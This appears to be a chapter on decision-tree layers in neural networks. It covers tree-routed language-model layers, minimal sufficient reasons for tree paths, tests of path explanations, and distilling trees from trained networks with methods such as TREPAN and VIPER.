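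However, the network doesn't use these clusters. Changing the number of clusters from 30 to 60 would group the images differently without changing any predictions. Two images in the same cluster still have different activations, and the next layer receives all of those differences. İrsoy and Alpaydın recommend starting with too many clusters rather than too few, but there is no correct number of clusters, whereas a hard tree has a definite number of leaves.

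Networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs) contain groups that are part of the computation. A ReLU outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. Having the same on-off pattern is an equivalence relation, like sharing a leaf. For a network with one hidden layer, the output is

f(x) = V·S·(Wx + b) + c,

where W and V are the weights of the two layers, b and c are their shifts, and S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Inputs with the same pattern have the same S, so the network applies the same linear formula to all of them. They share a computation but not an output, as in a tree with small networks at its leaves. With more layers, the same holds for the combined pattern of all units.

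Grouping inputs by pattern is difficult because there can be too many patterns. With 100 units there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conceivable patterns. Many of these are geometrically impossible. For example, ten units with two input variables can produce at most 56 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns. But in a network with many input variables and thousands of units, almost every input may have its own pattern, and a group with only one input doesn't show a reader which inputs the model treats alike.

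A hard tree layer sorts inputs into a small number of exact groups. A six-level tree has at most 64 groups, each boundary has a formula, and the model uses the groups to compute its output. The groups are nested, so a reader can start with the two formed at the root, such as the edge and centre games in the Connect Four tree, and divide them only where necessary.

However, a leaf number discards a lot of information. It doesn't show how close an input is to a boundary or how inputs in the same leaf differ. It also doesn't show similarities between inputs on different branches. The gull and the robin are both birds, but the tree separates them at the root, so their paths share no later nodes. An ordinary network's activations can represent "bird" and "sky" at the same time, whereas a single tree has to split on one before the other. A tree extracted from those activations after training has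 the same limitation.

### Tree-routed layers in language models

Language models would be an obvious place to look for leaf groups, since people can read their inputs. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the standard design, attention layers that bring in information from other tokens alternate with feedforward layers that process each token separately. A tree can replace a feedforward layer and send each token down one path.

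Researchers have done this mainly for speed. Belcak and Wattenhofer mention interpretability as a possible use of the regions in their fast feedforward networks, but their accuracy tests are all on image classification. *Exponentially Faster Language Modelling* (2023) applied the design to a language model similar to BERT, an early transformer for tasks such as classifying text. Each of its feedforward layers has 4,095 neurons and uses only 12 of them for each token, or about 0.3%, although the paper prints 0.03%.

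*Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to text-generating models with more than a billion parameters. Its layer contains several trees side by side. At each node a token visits, the layer computes a value z from the token's features. The sign of z determines the next branch, and a non-linear function of z determines how much the node adds to the output. Tokens that reach the same leaf therefore pass through the same nodes, but those nodes add different amounts to the output for each token.

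A token belongs to one leaf group in every tree, so four trees of four leaves each give 256 possible combinations. Two tokens can share a leaf in every tree of one layer and still lead to different predictions. This is because transformers add each layer's input to its output, so later layers also receive information that did not pass through the trees.

Sedghi and colleagues found that the groups in these models were very uneven. Across model sizes, depths and tasks, the leftmost path received more than half of all visits, and another path received over 15%. In trees of depth 7, about 20% of the leaves received no tokens. When one leaf takes more than half of the tokens, two tokens picked at random share it at least a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% for sharing any leaf in a balanced tree with 32 leaves. Sharing the large leaf is therefore weak evidence that two tokens are alike.

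Sedghi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the non-linear function, which lets much more of the gradient through when z is positive. Their analysis predicts that z drifts upwards, but their printed routing rule sends inputs right when z is positive, and more of the measured visits go left, so the exact cause is unclear. Applying the function after adding up the nodes produced much more even groups but made the models slightly worse. At depth 5, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 27.7 to 29.8, compared with 23.8 for an ordinary layer.

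The trees were also tested on a toy task, a checkerboard with two input variables. A plot of the regions they learned confirms that inputs from different parts of the board follow different paths. It can't show whether the groups in a language model correspond to grammar, topic or anything else a person would recognise.

*Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) uses hard trees in a recurrent model that reads text one byte at a time, or DNA one base at a time. In each routed layer, a tree selects one of many "experts", small sets of weights that update the layer's memory. The tree's inputs are the current byte and the memory of the layer below, so the same letter can reach different leaves in different contexts. On Wikipedia text, routing by the byte alone made predictions worse by 0.153 bits per byte, which suggests that context is an important part of what each leaf represents.

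In Yggdrasil, the distance between leaves also has some meaning. Every node stores an adjustment to the weights, and an expert's weights are the scaled sum of the adjustments along its path. Experts that share most of a path therefore share most of their adjustments, although adjustments near the leaves can still become large enough to make the experts behave differently.

*BRANCH-MoE* provides some evidence on closeness in a tree, but from tabular data. Its model sends each input to four of 16 experts at the leaves. On three datasets, experts chosen together were only somewhat closer in the tree than random pairs, with an average distance of 0.71 to 0.72 compared with 0.817. Because each input reaches four leaves, grouping inputs that have exactly the same four gives an equivalence relation, while grouping those that share at least one does not.

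There appears to be no published study of which tokens share a leaf in a tree-routed language model. The closest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses among experts without a tree. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found no obvious relation between experts and topics such as biology or philosophy, and only a slight one for mathematics. But the tokens that indent code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. These groups seem to depend more on the form of the text than on its subject.

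*Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports sharper groups. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, one expert received 78% of the code tokens and 65% of the mathematical ones, and another received 71% of the proper nouns. Although most code went to the first expert, that expert's tokens may not be mostly code. If 2% of the sample were code and the 16 experts had equal loads, 156 of the first expert's 625 tokens, or 25%, would be code. A report on leaf groups should give both the percentage of a token type that reaches a leaf and the percentage of the leaf's tokens that are of that type.

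*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared the routing of the token "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Of all the experts used for "bank" in either phrase, 14.3% were used in both at each of the first two routing steps, and 33.3% at the third. The paper concludes that routing depends on meaning. With four experts per step, these percentages would correspond to one, one and two shared experts, so the result is based on very few routing choices. The routing of "bank" might differ almost as much between two sentences about rivers, and comparing such sentences would show how much of the difference comes from the word's meaning.

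## Testing whether a path explanation is right

In the credit tree, a 22-year-old with no existing loan and a large balance follows the path "no existing loan, balance of at least 10,354.5, age at most 26.5" to a refusal. People can read four different claims into such a path:

- The tree computed these splits and got these results.
- The conditions suffice for the output, so anyone who meets them gets the same answer.
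- Every condition is necessary, so the others would not guarantee the output without it.
- The conditions are the model's reasons for the output.

Only the claim about what the tree computed is true by construction in every tree layer. Anyone with the model can rerun the input and get the same gate values. The conditions on the path are also enough to determine the output in a hard tree with fixed leaves and no connection that bypasses it, but in a soft tree, leaves off the path also contribute. Even in the hard credit tree, not all the conditions on this path are needed for the refusal. Having no loan and a large balance could only have helped the applicant, and the tree refuses everyone aged 26.5 or under, so age alone guarantees the refusal.

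### Conditions that a path doesn't need

The smallest example is a tree for "a or b", where a and b are each 0 or 1. The tree tests a and outputs 1 if a = 1. Otherwise it tests b and outputs its value. The input a = 0, b = 1 follows the path "a = 0 and b = 1", but b = 1 alone guarantees an output of 1. The condition a = 0 is on the path only because the tree tests a first.

Testing b first would move the problem to the input a = 1, b = 0. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that this happens with any number of variables. Every tree that correctly computes "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ" has a path with m conditions where one would be enough. Whichever variable the tree tests first, a 1 ends the path and a 0 means the tree must still compute the "or" of the remaining variables. The longest path to an output of 1 therefore tests m −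 1 variables that are 0 before it reaches one that is 1. The credit tree is an example with m = 3, since it refuses an applicant who has a loan, has a low balance or is too young.

A minimal sufficient reason is a set of conditions that guarantees the output, with no smaller part that also guarantees it. Izza and colleagues' method finds one for a hard tree whose splits each test one variable:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path.
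2. Provisionally drop the conditions on one variable.
3. Walk through the tree from the root. Where a split tests a variable that still has a condition, follow only the branches that the condition allows. At every other split, follow both branches.
4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different output, put the conditions back. Otherwise leave them out.
5. Do the same for each of the other variables on the path.

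For the 22-year-old, dropping the loan condition makes the other branch at the root reachable, but that branch also ends in a refusal. Dropping the balance condition doesn't change the outcome either. Dropping the age condition makes the approval leaf reachable, so the age condition stays and the reason is "age at most 26.5".

The method walks the tree once per variable, so it is fast even for large trees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) uses essentially the same check, fixing some features and testing whether only leaves of one class remain. The result can depend on the order in which the method drops variables, and it isn't always the shortest possible reason. The check also treats every combination of values as possible, including ones that never occur, so the method may keep a condition that makes no difference in practice.

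It is tempting to relax the definition, so that a reason has to guarantee the output for only 95% of inputs, for example. This could shorten many explanations, but *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding such a reason can be computationally hard even for an ordinary decision tree. (The percentage refers to inputs and has nothing to do with path probabilities.)

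### How common redundant conditions are

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees from two tree-learning programs, IAI and ITI, using 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's trees tested at least one variable that wasn't needed to determine the output. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively. In IAI's tree for a dataset on buying cars, 86% of the paths were redundant, and on average 45% of the variables on those paths were unnecessary. For some complex datasets, a path had more than seven redundant variables for each necessary one.

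Even in published examples of trees from programs that search for the best small tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. Removing the redundancy took at most 0.4 seconds per IAI tree, compared with an average of 70 seconds for training.

Redundancy tends to increase with depth because a longer path can contain more conditions that matter only on other branches. These rows from *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) show this pattern and one exception.

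| Dataset | IAI depth | IAI redundant paths | ITI depth | ITI redundant paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 6 | 8% | 26 | 61% |
| Recidivism | 6 | 28% | 15 | 53% |
| Mushroom | 6 | 80% | 5 | 50% |
| Monk3 | 6 | 61% | 2 | 33% |
| New-thyroid | 3 | 33% | 14 | 26% |

Conventional algorithms produced all these trees, so the percentages may not carry over to tree layers. The proof about "or" does carry over, because it covers every exact tree, however it was learned. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too harsh, since a fast procedure can shorten the explanations. But if people are shown raw paths, a good share of the conditions will probably be irrelevant.

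### What changes with oblique and soft splits

With oblique splits, the same variable can appear in every condition, so it makes more sense to ask which variables' values guarantee the output. Take the split 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0.7 from the discussion of crispification, with both variables between 0 and 1. The input (0.2, 0.9) goes left, and x₁ = 0.2 alone guarantees this, since the sum can't exceed 0.12 + 0.5 = 0.62. The input (0.5, 0.9) goes right, but neither value alone guarantees this. The explanation of a single split can therefore need one variable for some inputs and both for others.

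*Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extends the check to whole trees of this kind. For every leaf with a different output, they combine the conditions on its path with the fixed values and check whether any input satisfies them all. If no such leaf is reachable, the fixed values are enough to guarantee the output. In one of their trees for deciding whether to buy a car, the path for a two-seater involves four variables, but the number of seats alone guarantees a "no".

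When all the variables are real numbers, each check on an oblique tree is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Carbonnel and colleagues stress that the speed depends on this assumption. For splits on several variables in general, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Whole-number variables such as pixel brightness can be treated as real numbers to keep the checks fast. If no real-valued input can reach a leaf, no whole-number input can either, so any reason found this way is still sufficient, though it may include more variables than necessary.

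In a soft tree with sigmoid gates, every input reaches every leaf to some degree, so the walk would reject every reason. The useful question is whether the mixture prediction can change class while the conditions hold, and a bound can answer it. Working upwards from the leaves, compute the lowest probability of "yes" that each node could give:

L = the minimum of (1 − g)·L_left + g·L_right over the gate values that the conditions allow.

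At a leaf, L is the stored probability of "yes". The expression is linear in g, so only the lowest and highest allowed values of g need to be checked. If L at the root is above 0.5, the conditions guarantee "yes".

The earlier tree has four leaves, with "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The greedy path to leaf A requires the gates at the root and the left split to be below 0.5, so the left side gives at least 0.85. Nothing restricts the gate on the right, so that side can be as low as 0.2, and the output at the root is at least 0.525. The two conditions therefore guarantee "yes", but narrowly. If leaf D held 0.1 instead of 0.2, the bound would drop to 0.475 and no longer guarantee "yes", although D isn't on the path. The bound can also be lower than necessary, because it is calculated with each gate at its worst value, even when no single input could produce all of those values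 together.

### Two trees with the same outputs and different paths

A tree that tests b first also computes "a or b". For the input a = 1, b = 1, its path is "b = 1", whereas the path in the original tree is "a = 1". Both are minimal sufficient reasons, so removing redundant conditions doesn't determine which one to give. The two trees agree on every output, but the original tree groups (1, 1) with (1, 0) in one leaf, while the other groups it with (0, 1).

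McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted how often this happens. For each of four datasets, they listed all the small trees that scored close to the best possible on the training data, then looked for trees that give the same output for every possible input. The table shows averages.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without trivial redundancies | Different functions |
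|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest after prison) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon acceptance | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Each function had about 5 to 12 trees, and still about two when trivial variants weren't counted. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, found that the method can report two equivalent trees as different, depending on the software. It never reports non-equivalent trees as equivalent, so if this flaw affected the counts, the real number of different functions is even lower.

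A simple test can determine whether two hard trees with one-variable splits are equivalent. The test pairs each leaf in one tree with each leaf in the other that has a different output. The trees are equivalent if no input can satisfy the paths to both leaves in any pair.

Listing every minimal sufficient reason, whether or not its variables are on the path, avoids an arbitrary choice. For a = 1, b = 1, the list contains "a = 1" and "b = 1" in both trees, because it depends only on the function's outputs. Izza and colleagues prefer to use only variables on the path, since they aim to explain that path. That is reasonable for someone debugging the tree, but an applicant would not learn that a second fact would have produced the same refusal. The drawback of the full list is that its length can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

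### Retraining with another seed

Gradient descent starts from random weights, so a new seed could easily put b at the root instead of a. If the new tree computes the same function, only the order of the tests has changed. A more serious problem arises if a and b nearly always agree in the training data, because one run might then produce a tree that tests only a, and another a tree that tests only b. Both trees would score well, but they would give different outputs on the rare inputs where a and b differ.

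No published work appears to measure how often a gradient-trained tree keeps the same paths when the seed changes. The closest result for such trees comes from DNDT, the model with a soft split for every variable, which ignored the same two of three variables in all ten runs on a small medical dataset. That is encouraging, but with only three variables the runs had few ways to differ.

Evidence from related models is mixed on whether repeated training runs produce the same tree. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) describes networks trained with a penalty that favours functions a small decision tree can imitate. With a strong penalty, seven of ten runs on an artificial dataset produced trees with the same structure, and the other three produced similar trees. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. These trees approximate a network and aren't part of it, but the result suggests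 that favouring simple trees also makes them more repeatable.

*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that, in ordinary neural models, an average of 40% to 60% of the most important units differed between random seeds. A tree layer on top of such a network would probably inherit some of this instability.

A path records what the deployed tree did, so getting a different path after retraining doesn't make it false. The difference does count against broader claims, such as "age determines credit risk in these data". Someone who challenges a decision could also fairly ask why the bank's reason depends on a random number used in training.

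### A correct path that rests on the wrong feature

With a backbone, the path begins after most of the computation is done. In the constructed example with birds and aeroplanes, a photograph of a gull turned right at the root because z was 0.86. The path records that turn exactly, but it doesn't show whether h₁, the feature behind the turn, responds to wings or to sky. Ji and colleagues warn that, without explicit constraints, intermediate values in a network may reflect spurious correlations. They are discussing networks that score their own input features, but a tree layer does nothing to prevent the same problem in its inputs.

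Real decision trees contain such features, including the patches of sky and leaf in ProtoTree's bird tree. Those patches were visible because ProtoTree shows a picture for each split. They would have stayed hidden if each split gave only weights for unnamed features.

A backbone can also make the path sensitive to changes that nobody can see. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that raising one of them over its full range would change z at some split by 0.001 on average, up or down. Now change every number by 8 of its 255 steps, always in the direction that raises z. If the network is roughly linear over this range, z rises by

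150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7.

That is enough to turn a gate of 0.10 into one of 0.93, though the photograph looks the same.

If a hard tree sends an input down the wrong branch, no later split can correct the mistake. Li and colleagues call this weakness "zero-tolerance of mistakes". Soft trees avoid it because the other branch still contributes to the output, but a tiny change to an input near a boundary can still switch the greedy path.

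In the best measured case, Hoffmann and colleagues used pixel changes of this size to move a prototype match from a bird's head to its stomach. They attacked ProtoPNet, which has no tree, so it is unknown how often such changes would send an image down a different path in ProtoTree. ProtoTree's paths survived cropping and rotation, but nobody designed those edits to mislead the model, so this is weak evidence about the worst case.

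### Four tests

Each of these tests works best if the tester writes down beforehand which result would count against the explanation.

**Moving one condition across its threshold** tests whether the output depends on that condition. If the explanation implies that the output would have been different without the condition, an unchanged output counts against it. Suppose a tree refuses an applicant with an existing loan and a low balance, and the path is "existing loan". Paying off the loan wouldn't help, because the tree would then refuse the applicant at the next split for the low balance. "Existing loan" is still a minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, so the test refutes only the claim that removing the loan would change the output. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the smallest set of variables whose change would alter the output, which here is the loan and the balance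 together.

Changing one variable in an oblique tree can move several splits at once, and with a backbone nobody can set a learned feature directly from the input. It is simpler to force one gate to a new value g′ and leave the others alone. The output then changes by

Δŷ = Pⁱ(x) · (g′ − g) · (V_right − V_left),

where Pⁱ(x) is the probability of reaching the split, g is the original gate value, and V_left and V_right are the average outputs of the two sides. In the tree with four leaves, forcing the root gate from 0.45 to 1 lowers the prediction from 0.572 to 0.230, which changes "yes" to "no". Forcing the gate at the left split from 0.48 to 1 lowers it only to 0.544. Both splits are on the greedy path, but only the root matters for the class.

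One test is to change the input while keeping it on the same path. In a hard tree with fixed leaves, the output must stay exactly the same. If it changes, something besides the path affects the prediction. In a soft tree, a single input that meets every condition on the path but gets a different class shows that the conditions aren't sufficient for the prediction. Random sampling can miss such an input, so it is worth computing the bound as well.

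For images, the tester can remove the object the explanation names and see whether the path stays the same. Suppose someone has labelled the root split in the bird example "wings". If the tester removes the gull and the empty sky still turns right, the label is wrong. The tester can also keep the gull and replace the sky with trees. If h₁ then falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and h₂ stays at 0.2, z falls from 0.86 to −0.74 and the gull turns left, which also counts against "wings". Edits can leave unnatural edges that affect the features too, so the tester should try several backgrounds and make similar edits elsewhere in the image for comparison.

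One test is to retrain the model on the same data with several seeds and compare the explanations. If the tree splits on named variables, the tester should compare the minimal sufficient reasons for each input rather than the raw paths, because paths can differ only in the order of their splits. If the outputs agree but the reasons often differ, the explanation is not a finding about the data. If the tree splits on features from a backbone, the weights can't be compared, because feature 12 in one run has no connection to feature 12 in another. The tester can instead take pairs of inputs that share a leaf in one run and count how many share a leaf in another. A count no higher than chance is evidence against the groups having a general meaning, although equivalent trees can also group inputs differently, as the "a or b" example shows.

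One test is to train the model on labels generated from a known rule, such as "yes if x₁ > 0.6 and x₂ ≤ 0.3", and check whether the minimal sufficient reasons recover the rule's variables and thresholds. A harder version adds a decoy variable that agrees with x₁ on 95% of the training inputs. A model whose paths test the decoy may still predict well, so high accuracy is not evidence that it found the right rule. Its accuracy should fall on new data where the decoy is random. Success in this test shows only that the training method can recover such a rule, not that it did so on real data.

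Two experiments from earlier chapters amount to tests with a planted flaw, and they had opposite results. In Kalra and Brown's pole-balancing experiment, splits on named variables showed that the limit on the cart's position was missing. In the image-compression experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, ProtoPNet's prototypes did not reveal the planted flaw. A planted flaw is much easier to see when the splits test named variables than when they test learned features.

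### What an exact record is worth

A path may have other faults, but its best defence is that it records exactly how the model routed the input. Ji and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods, which explain a network after training, often fail to capture how it processes its inputs. A reader may be unable to tell when such an approximation is poor. Anyone who doubts a path can run the input again and compare the gate values.

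This helps when someone has to audit a decision. With a hard tree on named variables, a bank can show which tests it applied and prove within a second which of them guaranteed a refusal. Izza and colleagues note that finding such guaranteed reasons is computationally hard for several other models.

A record can be exact without explaining much. A list of every activation in a network is exact, and so is the gradient behind a saliency map, as a gradient. A path is better than such a list because it is short and, in a hard tree with fixed leaves, determines the output. When a soft tree spreads an input over many leaves, no single path determines the output. When a backbone computes the tree's inputs, the path is still exact but records only the last few steps of the computation. Those steps would look the same whether the tree sent the gull image right because of the bird's wings or because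 of the sky.

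## Comparing with trees and rules distilled from a finished network

People often need to explain a network that has no tree layer. They can distill a tree from it by running the network on many inputs and training the tree to reproduce its outputs. The distilled tree also has decision paths, but it only describes the network and can be wrong about it, whereas a tree layer helps compute the prediction. If a bank's network rejects an applicant and the distilled tree approves her, the tree's path doesn't explain the rejection. Even if both reject her, the network's decision may depend on different factors from those in the tree's path.

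This problem disappears if the bank replaces the network with the distilled tree, as Frosst and Hinton propose. They use the network only as a teacher and make every prediction with the tree, so the tree can't misdescribe how a prediction was made.

### Learning from soft targets

Frosst and Hinton first train a network on labelled data. They then mix its class probabilities with the true labels to get a soft target for each training input. They train a soft tree on these targets by gradient descent, with their balance penalty. A soft target carries more information than a plain label. For example, a target of 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8" shows that an image of a 3 looks a little like an 8. The network can also label extra inputs, which helps most near the bottom of the tree, where few examples reach each split.

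| Dataset | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four outcomes | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Capital letters, described by simple measurements (Letter) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

In these 2017 results, distillation closed about half of the gap to the network on the digits but only a sixth on the letters, where the teacher was a group of networks.

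The gap in accuracy means that the distilled tree and its teacher must disagree on at least 95.9 − 81.0 = 14.9% of the letters, since they disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong. Someone could reasonably deploy this tree, but it would be a poor explanation of the networks it was distilled from.

### Asking the network questions

The best-known early method for describing a network that stays in use is TREPAN, from 1996. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treat the network as a black box that can classify any input they choose. Their method works like this:

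1. Replace every training label with the class that the network predicts.
2. Expand the node with the most room for improvement, measured as the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training inputs reach that node, generate more that meet all the conditions on its path, and have the network classify them.
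4. Find the best test on one variable, then try to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. Make a node a leaf once it is very likely that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same class. Stop when the tree has 15 splits.

The third step ensures that even the lowest splits have enough data. TREPAN also needs no access to the network's weights, so it works for any kind of classifier.

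Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and fidelity. They define fidelity as the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network predict the same class. C4.5 is a conventional tree algorithm, trained here on the true labels. The last column follows from the other figures, as explained below.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network errors the tree doesn't reproduce |
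|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 10% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 60% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 42% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 17% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and smaller. For protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5. Counting splits somewhat understates the size of TREPAN's trees, because one m-of-n test can combine several conditions, but those 10 splits contained 36 conditions, still far fewer than C4.5's 155 splits.

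### What a fidelity figure can hide

Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test inputs, and a tree distilled from it has a fidelity of 95%, so the two models disagree on 50 inputs. If all 50 are among the network's errors, the tree misdescribes half of the cases that people most want explained. In a task with two classes, the tree would also be right on all 50, which would make it an excellent replacement for the network, with an accuracy of 95% compared with the network's 90%.

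The last column of the table shows how often this happened with TREPAN. When two models disagree in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of inputs on which only the network is right, and b the share on which only the tree is. Then a + b is 1 minus the fidelity, and a − b is the network's accuracy minus the tree's, so

b = ½ · [(1 − fidelity) − (network accuracy − tree accuracy)].

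For the promoters, b is ½ · (14.3 − 3.0) = 5.65 percentage points. The network was wrong on 9.4% of the inputs, so the tree gave a different answer for about 60% of the network's errors. A biologist using this tree to find out why the network misclassified a sequence would usually have read a path to the correct class. The same calculation works for any distilled tree on a two-class task and needs only three published figures.

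A trivial tree can also have high fidelity. If a network rejects 97% of applicants, a tree that rejects everyone has a fidelity of 97%. Fidelity should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the fidelity of a tree that always gives the network's most common output.

Fidelity on familiar data is also a poor guide to fidelity on unfamiliar data. Suppose that two yes-or-no variables, a and b, agree on every input used to build and test the tree. The network relies on b, but the tree tests a. The tree's fidelity is 100% on this data and 0% on later inputs where a and b differ. An applicant who relies on the tree and changes only a will be refused again.

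TREPAN's generated inputs partly protect against this. TREPAN draws each variable's value separately, so a and b would often differ in these inputs, and the network's answers would show that only b matters. But separate draws also produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The network wasn't trained on such cases, so its answers for them are arbitrary, and the tree may use splits to describe those answers.

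In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) distilled networks into ordinary decision trees with high fidelity on three small tasks, each with four or five variables. Fidelity averaged 97.5% for predicting incomes, 96.8% for house prices and 96.5% for heart disease. They warn that an oversimplified tree could lead people to edit irrelevant variables, though they found no clear sign of this within the narrow range of fidelity they observed.

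People still found the trees hard to use. Fifteen participants who saw such a tree correctly predicted the network's output in 77.1% of the income cases, 61.9% of the house-price cases and 74.4% of the heart cases. Their house-price score was hardly better than the 61.6% they reached without looking at the tree. Other participants, who could rewrite the rules and so change the network, scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, partly because they were predicting a model based on their own rules.

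Like any tree, a distilled tree can also contain conditions that its output doesn't need. Removing them shortens the explanation of the tree but doesn't make it a more accurate explanation of the network.

### Imitating a policy

Distilling an agent's policy has an additional difficulty, because each action affects which states come next. A tree trained only on states that the network visits has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with VIPER, which repeats four steps:

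1. Let an agent act and record the states it visits. The network controls the agent in the first round, and the latest tree controls it in every later round.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from this data, choosing states more often when a wrong action there would cost more.
4. Train an ordinary decision tree on the new set.

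After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The weight in the third step is

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward from state s if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the agent takes action a first and then follows the network. In a state where the best action leads to a reward of 10 and the worst to 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the worst action would let the pole fall and leads to 0, the weight is 10, so VIPER draws that state 100 times as often.

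Bastani and colleagues use a constructed task to show why plain fidelity to the network is the wrong goal. Choosing by fidelity would favour a policy that earns nothing over one that earns almost the full reward. The first differs from the network's policy on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, while the second differs on a fixed share.

In their tests, VIPER produced trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that earned perfect rewards in pole balancing, a toy version of Pong, and Atari Pong. For Atari Pong, the tree received object positions instead of pixels. The trees were about a tenth of the size of those from DAGGER, an earlier method without the weighting. A tree with hundreds of nodes is still a lot to read, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't offer the best possible balance between size and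 performance.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly for mathematical proofs. For toy Pong, they found a starting position from which the tree would lose. After making the paddle slightly longer, they proved that the tree never loses. Such a proof covers only the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree instead of the network.

VIPER needs a simulator in which the tree can act and an estimate of how good each action is. Apart from that, the teacher can come from any single-agent reinforcement-learning algorithm, as *MAVIPER* (2022) notes. VIPER is fast if the teacher network already exists. In tests reported in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, it could take 8 hours, but most of that went into training the teacher. Training a tree directly usually took at most 2 hours.

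The main risk is that no small tree can imitate the network well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that VIPER's policies perform poorly in that case.

### Rules and trees from hidden layers

TREPAN and VIPER use only a network's inputs and outputs. *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs* (Mouton and Davel, 2022) describes two methods that use the hidden activations, CRED and DeepRED. CRED fits trees to the activations of a network with one hidden layer and expresses the result in terms of the inputs. DeepRED extends this to several hidden layers.

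For example, a first tree might give the rule "if h₁ > 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.2, then refuse", where h₁ and h₂ are hidden units. Another tree then describes when h₁ exceeds 0.5 in terms of the previous layer, and so on down to the inputs. Substituting each description into the rule that uses it can produce a very large number of rules. If a rule has three conditions and each can be met in four ways, it becomes 4³ = 64 rules after a single layer. Small errors also accumulate. If two steps are each right for 97% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are right for about 94%. Mouton and Davel consider DeepRED too computationally demanding for tasks with many inputs, such as image classification.

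In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) also work through the layers. They trace how individual inputs activate each layer, turn each trace into a decision path and merge the paths into one tree. Their prototype runs on feedforward and convolutional networks. Merging the paths of some inputs doesn't by itself guarantee that the tree matches the network on others, so fidelity on new inputs still needs measuring, despite the word "equivalent" in the title.

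Mouton and Davel's own method keeps the trees small by stopping at a single layer. For each training image, they record which units in that layer are on. They label each distinct pattern with the class of most images that share it, then train an ordinary tree to predict the class from the pattern. The table shows the results for networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, trained on 55,000 images of digits. The networks themselves classified about 98% of test images correctly.

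| Hidden layer | Distinct patterns | Splits in the tree | Test accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

The tree for the last layer has nine splits, the fewest that can separate ten classes. It can be this small because the network has already separated the classes almost completely by that layer. One split tests unit 66, which is on only for zeros, so the rule "if unit 66 is on, the digit is a 0" is true but explains very little. The tree for the first layer is close to the pixels, but its 4,682 splits are too many to read. A tree layer behind a backbone has the same limitation, although its splits are part of the network's own computation.

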